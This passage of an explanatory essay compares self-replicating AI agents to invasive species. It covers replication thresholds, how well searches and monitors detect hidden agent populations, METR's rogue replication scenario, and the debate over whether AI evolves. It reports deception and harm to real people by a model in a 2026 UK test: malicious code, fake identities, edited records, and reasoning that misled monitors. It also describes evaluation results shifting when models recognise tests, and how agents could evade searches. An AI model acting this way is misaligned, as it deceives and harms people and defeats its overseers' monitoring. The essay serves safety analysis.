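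The basic model also assumes that machines never run out. In a version with a limit, each success yields fewer new copies as the population approaches its carrying capacity *K*, as in the logistic equation. With *K* at 133,000, the estimate for two million television boxes, the threshold stays close to 463. Growth stops at about 50,000 copies, well short of *K*, because new copies on the remaining machines no longer outnumber the losses. If *K* is below about 10,000, the population shrinks at every size because machines become scarce before the group is large enough to succeed often.

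Crawley and Tanaka test what happens when cooperation becomes less efficient in larger groups. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of copies, in proportion to *N*^0.72, the threshold rises from 463 to 1,714. In a second version, a bottleneck such as a single coordinator makes the total work level off, on a scale of 1,500 copies. The threshold is then about 550, but if β is below 0.026, every population shrinks. In a third, copies get in each other's way so much that total work falls once there are more than 1,500 of them. The population then grows only between 761 and 2,610 copies, and a larger population shrinks back towards 2,610.

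The agents at OpenAI ran into some of these problems. Their coordinator complained of duplicated effort, and agents overwrote each other's work or mistook one agent for another. The list of messages grew so long that some agents set up separate mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agents developed these remedies within five days, so a bottleneck that shows up in a short test may not last.

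### If larger groups are easier to find

The basic model gives each copy the same risk of being shut down however many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka mention that larger populations might be easier to detect but don't work out the consequences. If their example is changed so that each copy's risk starts at its original value at 16 copies and rises by 3 percent of its previous value with each doubling of the population, the threshold rises from 463 to about 2,900. With an increase of 5 percent, no population of any size grows. The largest increase that still allows growth is a little above 4 percent.

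Such small increases are enough because cooperation in this example prevents only 2.4 percent of failures with each doubling of the group. If β were 0.07, ruling out growth at every size would require an increase of almost 9 percent per doubling.

Size did attract attention at OpenAI, though not reliably. On 4 July heavy activity by an earlier set of agents knocked out the service they were using for messages. This set off a security investigation, and OpenAI replaced the service and wiped the messages. Within days the next set of agents had built a new message board. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

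### Testing and pacing

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on a few agents can't show that a large population would be safe. They propose "ecological red teaming", in which a laboratory measures, in a controlled environment, how the success rate rises with group size. The laboratory would also estimate how many copies the captured machines could support and how quickly defenders would shut copies down. They also propose "population pacing", which means gradually increasing the number of agents while keeping it below the estimated threshold. Laboratories would repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, because a more capable model has a lower threshold.

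The estimate might need repeating even when the model stays the same. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues, in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, found that the strength of the spongy moth's Allee effect differs between regions. Walter, Grayson and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Variability in Allee Effects of Invading Gypsy Moth Populations*, found that the threshold also varies over time, and that only neighbouring regions have thresholds that rise and fall together. A threshold for AI agents would similarly depend on where they ran and how well people defended the machines around them.

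Measuring β would take many trials. Suppose a laboratory knows that groups of 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time and now tests groups of 64. The larger groups should succeed 11 percent of the time if β is 0.01, 14 percent if it is 0.035 and 18 percent if it is 0.07. A hundred trials would leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the laboratory could not tell whether the threshold was 86 copies or 2 million. Testing even larger groups would make the differences clearer, but each trial would cost more and bring the laboratory closer to the group size it was trying to avoid.

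It also isn't obvious which agents a limit should count. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to be isolated, so a limit based on planned team sizes would have treated them as tens of thousands of separate populations of one. A useful limit would have to cover all the agents that could find a way to communicate, including those working on different tasks.

Pacing restrains only developers who agree to it, and somebody who launches a thousand copies of an open-weight model may not. Defenders can raise the loss rate no matter who launched the agents. In the paper's example, shutting copies down a quarter faster raises the threshold from 463 to about 2,900, so a population of 1,000 copies would shrink instead of growing.

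## Hiding from a search: METR's rogue replication scenario

Nobody can shut down a copy without finding it first. Slow the Spread works because its traps find moth colonies early, and a moth can do nothing to make the traps miss it. An AI agent that knows people are looking for it may be able to change its behaviour to avoid detection. If it can, a search that finds no copies is much weaker evidence that there are none.

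### A scenario from 2024

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how a population of AI agents might establish itself outside anyone's control. First, a capable model's weights get out and agents start running on them without an owner. The agents earn or steal money and computing power, which they use to run more copies. As the population grows, it scatters into hidden groups that the authorities can't shut down, and eventually it is large enough to do serious harm. Apart from the evasion, this is close to the biologists' sequence of introduction, establishment, spread and impact.

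How large such a population could grow depends on where it gets its machines. Stolen television boxes might support about 133,000 copies. Rented machines have no such fixed limit, but the agents have to pay for them. Suppose a machine costs $50 a day and a new copy needs a month's rent, $1,500, in advance. A copy that earns $60 a day saves $10 and can pay for one offspring after 150 days, so the population would double more slowly than a spongy moth colony. A copy that earns $150 a day needs only 15 days. Total income also limits the population's size, since $100 million a year could keep about 5,500 such machines running.

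Shutting down a dispersed population is hard because the authorities have to find every group. Suppose there are 100 groups, and a search has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all of them is 0.6 percent, and on average five survive. If the number of groups then doubled every three days, the pace assumed earlier for copies on television boxes, there would be 100 again in about 13 days. Police forces have similar trouble with hacker networks, which often re-form after a raid.

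This calculation assumes that finding one group doesn't help investigators find others. Copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so investigators who learn which mistakes exposed one group may recognise others. To prevent that, the agents would have to make each group operate differently, which takes skill and effort.

METR gave the scenario lower priority than other dangers. The case for this is that AI agents able to survive and multiply may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. A hidden population would have to compete for processors with companies that buy them openly, and chip makers and cloud providers could probably shut it out of most of the supply. It would need much greater abilities, or far more resources, to threaten a whole society. An AI system with those abilities might be dangerous even if it never copied itself.

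Since 2024, the early stages have become much less speculative. Open-weight models have copied themselves from machine to machine in Palisade's tests, and researchers can now estimate how long each copy takes. METR's assessments have also changed. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, METR still thought that small improvements on models of that generation were unlikely to create a risk of rogue replication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active search. However, nobody can inspect every machine on the internet, as a company can in its own data centres.

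### What a negative survey is worth

Biologists rarely see a whole population, so they have to judge from traps, cameras and samples whether a species is present. Any survey may miss a population that is there. The probability that it finds one is the detection probability, *d*. If π is the probability of presence before the search, the probability after *n* surveys that all find nothing is

*P* = π(1 − *d*)^*n* / [π(1 − *d*)^*n* + 1 − π]

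Suppose a population is as likely to be present as absent, and each survey has a 50 percent chance of detecting it if it is present. Three surveys in a row would all miss it one time in eight. If there is no population, all three are certain to find nothing. After three negative surveys, the probability that the population is present is therefore 1/8 divided by 9/8, or 11 percent.

Now suppose the population responds to the search, and the detection probability falls to 10 percent. Three surveys would miss it 73 percent of the time, and if they find nothing, the probability that it is still there is 42 percent. The searchers learn very little from the same three empty surveys.

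They may not know which situation they are in. The last column of this table assumes a 50% chance that a population, if present, is one that hides.

| Negative surveys in a row | Still there, if *d* is 50% | Still there, if *d* is 10% | Still there, if either is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 47% | 41% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | 15% |
| 28 | practically zero | 5% | 3% |

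Ten negative surveys almost rule out a population that doesn't hide. The 15 percent chance left in the last column comes nearly all from the possibility of a hidden population. More surveys of the same kind would reduce it only slowly, so searchers would do better to look for a method the population can't evade.

The formula also assumes that each survey is an independent attempt. Traps for male spongy moths catch nothing outside the few weeks when adults fly, so three negative surveys in January would be worthless. Repeating a search is equally useless if it looks in the wrong place each time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The company found three. In August it found a fourth among runs that also had internet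 access but that it had overlooked the first time, so repeating the original search would never have found this case.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again tests the search itself. If the search had a 50 percent chance of detecting each one, it would have found all four just 6 percent of the time. Biologists similarly survey places where they already know a species lives, to measure how often they miss it.

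Such a test only measures how well searchers detect cases like the known ones. A defender could put harmless test copies on a network and count how many the searchers find, but a high score would not show that the searchers could find an agent that was trying to hide from them.

### Camouflage and strategy

Many invasive species are hard to find even though they don't try to hide, often just because there are few of them, as with the first spongy moths in Medford. A population of AI agents could also go unnoticed because it is small, or because it runs on neglected machines.

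Camouflage is a closer match for hiding, and it can evolve in response to people. Farmers in East Asia weeded rice fields by hand for centuries, pulling up the barnyard grass they could recognise. The plants that looked most like rice survived, and one form of barnyard grass is now hard to tell from young rice. Selection produced this resemblance over many generations, without any plant knowing how farmers searched. The resemblance doesn't protect the grass against methods that don't rely on looks, such as a herbicide that kills barnyard grass but not rice.

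Some animals also react to a searcher within their own lifetimes. Cockroaches run from light, and a mouse that has escaped from a trap may avoid traps afterwards. Ecologists call such a mouse "trap-shy" and correct their population estimates for this behavior. These animals respond to something that has already happened to them, and can't find out in advance that an exterminator is coming.

An agent that hides strategically adapts to the searchers' plan. If it can read, it might learn from a public notice what investigators are looking for and change its behaviour before they arrive. The detection probability then depends partly on what information the agent has, so a figure measured last year may be wrong this year even if the searchers' tools are the same. Managers of the moth programme can publish a map of every trap without reducing the catch, but investigators looking for an AI agent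 have reason to keep part of their plan secret and vary the timing at random to make the search harder to predict.

### What hiding costs

Hiding slows an agent's replication. If caution makes each attempt to set up a copy take ten times as long, the agent must survive about ten times as long to make the same number of copies, and even then its population would grow only a tenth as fast.

Hiding also doesn't protect copies from losses unrelated to a search. Infections disappear from household devices even when nobody notifies the owner. At the rate this happens, an agent that occupied two television boxes and made only one attempt a week would leave at most 0.3 offspring, even if 84 percent of its attempts succeeded. The population would die out even if nobody searched for it.

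Growth makes a population easier to find. If a survey had a 1 percent chance of detecting each copy, it would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 copies, and a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 100. For that chance to stay at 10 percent with 100 copies, each copy would have to be ten times harder to detect.

Splitting into separate groups protects the population as a whole only if the groups communicate little, since messages between them can lead investigators from one to the next. But groups that don't communicate can't pool their work, so each must reach the threshold on its own. With the threshold of 463 copies from Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 100 isolated groups would need 46,300 copies in total, and a group of 463 is harder to hide than a group of five. Agents that can replace their losses without help would not need such large groups.

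Replication also leaves physical traces. Moving a large set of weights shows up in network records, and running a model takes electricity. The home-built computer with three old data-centre chips, at an assumed 900 watts, would use about 650 kilowatt-hours a month, over two thirds of an average American household's consumption, and its owner would notice the bill. A television box at 5 watts would add less than a dollar a month, so power use is more likely to expose the fast machines than the slow ones. Neither trace would stand out in a data centre, so investigators there would need to know which jobs should be running.

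Planning can leave a trace too, because today's most capable models do their hardest thinking in written text. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Someone who runs an agent on their own hardware may not monitor its reasoning, so this safeguard protects AI companies better than it protects the rest of the internet.

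### The UK test of July 2026

The best-documented case of an AI agent deceiving people outside a laboratory comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, it was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

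According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of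 dishonesty".

The agent deceived people about who it was and what its code did, but it did not stay hidden from a search. Its submission and fake accounts were on a public website. One agent left public messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. The agent set off AISI's alarm with a transfer it made while trying to get around a restriction on that website. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

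The activity had begun on 25 July, however, and went on for about three days before the alarm, mainly because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The delay therefore doesn't show that the agents were good at hiding. They also didn't try to break out of the test environment, and the behaviour that AISI describes doesn't include setting up copies of themselves.

### When the target notices the test

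AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), together with a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the technical report, the researchers replayed the worst run in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

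Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they have only indirect evidence for this. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor probably would not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

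If the researchers are right, this resembles the barnyard grass more than strategic hiding, because training would have favoured reasoning that happens to look harmless without the model planning to fool anyone. Such reasoning would still lower the detection probability, and a searcher who looked only for signs of a deliberate plan would miss it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 percent and none. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and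 Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A behavioural test is a kind of survey, and a model that recognises it can change the result. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 percent of the tests, it will attack in only 3 percent of them, and its developers may conclude that they have nearly solved the problem. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to mislead them, because it may be more careful when it thinks about how people will judge its actions.

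Awareness of being tested can also raise the attack rate, because a model that thinks everything is simulated may see no harm in attacking. In 89 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, and it attacked in 32 percent of runs. The 32 percent figure may overstate how often it would attack real people.

Neither the incident nor the later tests included an agent that stayed hidden while people searched for it. An agent that succeeded would not appear in an incident report, so the lack of known cases is a negative survey. AISI has searched its older records for similar behaviour (about 40,000 of them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). The most advanced agents that METR examined in early 2026 were noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering.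 They often deceived people to finish a hard task, but METR knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. While agents are poor at stealth, searches have a good chance of finding them, so a negative result is fairly reassuring, but it will become less so as agents get better at hiding.

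## Made and bred by people: the dispute over evolvable AI

Natural selection shaped the spongy moth's habits, but people largely shape an AI model's habits by choosing what it learns from, rewarding some of its behaviour and deciding which versions to release. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued in print about whether this human origin makes AI safer than a wild organism. They agree that AI systems can evolve in some sense, but disagree about who does the selecting and how long people will control it.

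### Selection without biology

Dan Hendrycks began the dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner.

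Hendrycks supports the first premise with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, even if none ever copies itself. When a company imitates a rival's successful model, the imitation inherits that model's traits.

Competition then favours the less scrupulous systems. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Companies and armies that are slow to hand decisions over to AI lose to those that do it sooner. Hendrycks adds that several generations of AI could pass within minutes, which would leave people little time to react.

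The claim about speed combines two kinds of generation. The copies in Palisade's chain appeared about 54 minutes apart, but they all had the same weights, and such fast copying has brought little variation so far. Training a new model with different weights takes far longer, and until now a company has then decided whether to release it.

### The case for domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, often by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which individuals reproduce, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. By this definition today's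 AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

An equation that Hendrycks cites shows why this matters. George Price published it in 1970, and it applies to anything that leaves copies:

Δ*Z* = [cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*wδ*)] / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for some trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *δ* is the average difference between those copies and the original. *Z* and *W* are the population averages of *z* and *w*. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, E(*wδ*), is the average of *w* times *δ* and covers changes during copying.

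Suppose that half the models in a population accept being shut down and half resist. If people copy the accepting models three times as often as the resisting ones, the accepting share rises from 50 to 75 percent in one generation. If the models copy themselves, and the resisting ones last long enough to leave three times as many copies, the accepting share falls to 25 percent. Both cases are natural selection by Lewontin's definition, but the covariance between accepting shutdown and number of copies is positive in the first and negative in the second. Hendrycks's second premise needs the second case, which Lewontin's conditions don't establish.

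Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. They concede that market competition can produce results nobody wanted, but doubt that it must. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. The comparison works best for faults that customers can see. A crash makes the news, and passengers avoid the airline, but a customer who buys a coding agent has no easy way to tell whether it would copy itself under unusual circumstances.

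### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels brought new terms to the dispute. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose that control. Their warning about the second scenario is based partly on experiments with digital organisms. In one of these, Tierra, small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared among them, followed by parasites of the parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

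AI could also evolve in ways that animals can't. According to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit traits its predecessors had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. A rat that learns to avoid poisoned bait can't pass that lesson on through its genes. AI agents already inherit acquired traits on a small scale. For example, Anthropic's small Qwen agents did better once they had their predecessors' notes.

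Abilities could also pass between lineages. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene that an unrelated species has already evolved. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could similarly predict what it needs to survive, then find code that does it. Boudry and Friederich had argued instead that such borrowing tangles the lines of descent, so that natural selection "loses traction". But bacteria swap genes all the time and natural selection still makes them resistant, which is a problem for that argument, as Boudry and Friederich half concede. Borrowing can make a population adapt faster even though it makes family trees harder to draw.

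The paper describes some current AI development methods as moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a coding agent, tests the new version and adds promising ones to an archive from which later versions descend. Boudry replied in a short commentary in the same journal, *Domesticated, not feral*, and at greater length in an online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. This seems right about who controls reproduction. The system automates the supply of variants, but a plant breeder who uses a machine to make crosses is still a breeder. However, the people who run the system no longer look at each variant, so they select only for what the tests measure.

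### Many breeders or an ecology?

In the evolvable AI paper, Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a common plan, and because they wanted different things, dogs became very different from one another. Many breeders with different tastes should therefore be less likely to produce one selfish type of AI.

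Boudry's answer holds for traits that spread only when people choose them. Suppose a hundred people each keep a different version of a model, and 99 of them would delete any version that copied itself. If versions multiply only when their owners copy them, the one careless owner has a hundredth of the population. But if that owner's version copies itself and doubles every day, it has 128 copies after a week and outnumbers all the others combined. Breeders' different preferences average out only while every breeder controls reproduction, and a single breeder can lose that control, as an amateur entomologist in Medford did with spongy moths.

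Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may select for obedience, but platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and attackers for skill at attacking. Boudry replies that these are still human choices, just as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive on purpose, and that blind evolution isn't needed to explain either. His reply explains well who is to blame, but it is less reassuring about the result, because a model that people have bred to evade filters or attack others would be well suited to operating outside anyone's control.

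A third objection is that developers breed AI for intelligence, and human control has depended on people being the more intelligent party. Farmers bred animals and plants for features such as milk and coat colour, which left them as easy to control as before. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control, and argues that a wish to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

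Chess programs are a weak test because chess skill is useless for anything else. Customers pay for agents that can finish long, awkward software jobs, such as setting up a copy on a new machine. Claude's rapid progress in Palisade's test came mostly from getting better at this setup work. The agents also didn't need a wish to spread, since they were following a prompt to do so. Boudry may be right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it, but developers are breeding agents for the trait that replication requires.

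### Containment that selects for escape

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. The two sides also agree on what could happen next. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to the overuse of antibiotics. They argue that any control less than 100 percent efficient "will select for the capability to circumvent the control".

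Suppose that 10,000 groups of agents are at large, and that 1 percent of them have a heritable feature that helps them escape searches. Each sweep by defenders misses half of these groups but only 5 percent of the others.

| Sweeps so far | Hardy groups left | Ordinary groups left | Hardy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 3 | 12 or 13 | 1 | 91% |

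The sweeps have selected for escape, as the argument predicts, but they have also removed more than 99.8 percent of the population. Four more sweeps in quick succession would leave less than one group on average. But if defenders stop after the third, the few survivors rebuild a population of mostly hardy groups, and the next sweep misses about half of it instead of about 5 percent.

The condition of 100 percent efficiency is therefore too strict. In this example, defenders win if they repeat their sweeps faster than the hardy groups double in number. That may be possible if agents on television boxes double every three days, but it is much harder if agents on fast machines double every three hours. Combining two unrelated methods also helps, because a group that escapes one may not escape the other. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated, and Boudry cites it in Quillette's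 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) to show how rarely eradication succeeds. It is also a counterexample to the strict condition. The vaccine didn't protect everybody who received it, and health workers never reached everybody, but the virus still died out without evolving to evade the vaccine.

For the argument to hold, the survivors must also differ from the rest in something they pass on. If every group has the same weights, notes and instructions, and some survive only by luck, the covariance in Price's equation is zero and a sweep selects for nothing. But an agent that plans may be able to adapt without selection, by working out why the other groups disappeared and changing its own behaviour, which no bacterium can do.

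Boudry expects an endless arms race rather than a catastrophe, citing malware and parasites as precedents. These precedents are less reassuring than they seem, because older computer worms could not adapt and parasites can kill most of their hosts.

### The exchange of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered Boudry's commentary on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They begin with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration states for environmental damage. It holds that when serious or irreversible harm threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and his colleagues conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

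Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that this principle has often done harm, because applying it means counting the risks of a new technology and ignoring the benefits people lose without it. One example is the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which Covid caused far more often. The Rio wording is milder than the way Müller and colleagues use it, since it refers to cost-effective measures and doesn't require planning for the worst case alone. But the disagreement matters little for self-replicating agents, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing them and it is hard to name a large benefit that such a ban would prevent.

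The reply also argues that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", or how they behave, and such tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 runs, a thousand test runs have a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. A million runs a day would produce about a hundred failures. Boudry answers that breeders have always worked like this, since they bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. But they also made mistakes. In the 1960s American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained too much of a natural poison, and it was off the market within a few years. Growers propagate potatoes as clones, so every Lenape plant had the fault, as every copy of a flawed model would. The recall worked because a potato variety depends on people to plant it.

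The two sides are furthest apart over deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI systems, whether their deception evolved or came from training, can gain leverage over people and could use it to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry objects to the word "deception" because in biology, deception benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't understand the trick, but its genes become more common if the trick works. Once a language model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception, learned from human writing.

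The UK institute's test partly supports this account of where deception comes from. Mythos 5 invented identities to finish a task, which gained it no offspring. In replays, it usually stopped when told not to attack, and an evolved deceiver would be unlikely to stop so easily. But Boudry's description applies to models in use, and training does have a feedback loop. If a grader rewards answers that only look correct, training strengthens whatever produced them. This doesn't require the model to have a motive, and the false answers still mislead the people who receive them.

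Deception can also help a population of agents spread even if the agents have no evolved interests. An agent whose prompt tells it to copy itself may lie to a system administrator to do so, just as it might lie to complete any other task. If the lie works, there are more copies, each with the same prompt. If some prompts work better than others, this creates the feedback loop that Boudry considers necessary, and deception that didn't originate through selection could then be selected for.

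The reply cites the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade as evidence that the danger is close. It misleadingly calls Palisade's result "unauthorized self-copying", though the researchers' prompt told the agents to copy themselves. It adds, more convincingly, that the ability to self-copy did not come from evolution but makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

### When does a system become a lineage?

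A week later, Rana and Singh tried to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems usable for regulators, who would need to know when a system has crossed from one to the other. They propose checking for five properties:

- the system can start new instances of itself
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
- something makes instances differ, such as rewriting or further training
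- some instances do better than others by a standard such as reward, popularity or survival
- the system can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or a cloud account

Palisade's chain clearly had the first, second and fifth, but it gave selection almost nothing to work on. The third was present only in small things such as file locations and start-up scripts, and the fourth was barely present because each copy had one target and the researchers stopped the chain after three hops.

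Ordinary commercial services can also have most of these properties. A company's software may start extra instances of an agent when demand rises, keep its memories and favour the versions that customers like. People remain in charge of such a service, so counting the properties would not distinguish it from a feral population. Rana and Singh add strict rules, including bans on unsupervised self-deployment and autonomous purchase of cloud computing. They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and model merges, which would help investigators trace a stray agent to its source. They emphasise measurable thresholds but give no numbers. One candidate measure is the reproduction number of copies that no person launched.

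### A habitat it already knows

Invasive species are usually unfamiliar to the native species they encounter. The birds of Guam had no defence against the brown tree snake because they had never met anything like it. AI agents are unfamiliar in some ways, but people trained them on human writing and trained many of them to use human software.

Biologists have proposed that an invasive species may first adapt to farms, towns or roadsides in its native range. It is then more likely to end up in cargo and to arrive in places similar to those it left. *Thermotolerance adaptation to human-modified habitats occurs in the native range* (Foucaud, Rey and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on the little fire ant. In the South American forests where the ant originated, the temperature stays below 30°C, but in places that people have altered it can reach 40°C. The researchers kept 8,790 worker ants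 from 11 populations in hot, dry air for three hours and counted the dead. Ants from altered habitats in the native range survived better than forest ants, and about as well as ants from introduced populations in Florida, Cameroon and New Caledonia. The simplest explanation is that the species adapted to heat before it left its native range.

Such evidence is rarely complete. In the ants, all the populations from altered habitats were clonal and all the forest populations were sexual, so the experiment could not separate the effect of habitat from that of reproduction. For plants, Bellini, Schrieber and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the complex pre-adaptations of invasive plants to anthropogenic disturbance*, list three things researchers must show: that a native population adapted to human disturbance, that the invaders descend from it, and that the invaders live with the same disturbance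 in their new home. Bellini and colleagues found no plant species for which anyone had shown all three.

The corresponding facts are easier to establish for AI agents. Developers know what they trained a model to do, an investigator can often identify an open-weight model, and the machines it would spread to run the same software that appears in its training. The match between old and new habitats that gave the animals their advantage is therefore present for AI agents too, and is probably stronger. The Toronto worm, for example, could read security notices that people had written for each other. But the match isn't perfect. Mythos 5 often argued that a person it was dealing with was simulated, even though it had reasons to think the person was real. That mistake would be natural for a model trained in simulations.

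Because AI agents are made by people, new ones also keep arriving. Developers release stronger models every few months, so if people wiped out one population of agents, the next might start from a more capable model. Biologists would count this as continuing propagule pressure, except that each introduction brings more capable agents. A feral population could also adopt a new open-weight model without waiting for its own descendants to improve. This weakens Boudry's argument that dangerous traits need millions of generations in the wild, because feral agents could acquire abilities from domesticated ones.

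On the other hand, the makers have powers no pest controller has. They can withhold a model's weights, test it thousands of times before release and retrain the next version. If a model escapes, its makers still have an exact duplicate to study, as AISI did when it replayed Mythos 5's worst run. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't alter or recall their copies.

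### Would good breeding last?

A reader of Boudry's first essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI trained to be docile might likewise stay fairly docile.

Feral animals and plants only partly support the reader's view. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviews both and concludes that going feral does not simply reverse domestication, and that the outcome depends on a population's history and the new pressures on it. But behaviour often shifts back. According to *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes*, dingoes hunt and socialise more like wolves than like dogs, and feral chickens on Kauai, Hawaii, brood more, as their wild ancestors do. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*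 adds that feral animals keep some marks of domestication but tend to lose their friendliness, the trait that matters most here.

Those changes took generations of selection on genes that varied. An agent that copies its weights exactly has no such variation. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in complex cells of at most one in ten billion per letter of DNA copied. At that rate, copying the 119-gigabyte file of Palisade's larger Qwen model would introduce nearly a hundred wrong bits. In practice, software checks for transmission errors and resends damaged data, so there are usually none. Both terms of Price's equation are then zero for any trait that lies wholly in the weights. The thousandth copy would be as docile as the first and as prone to any faults left by training.

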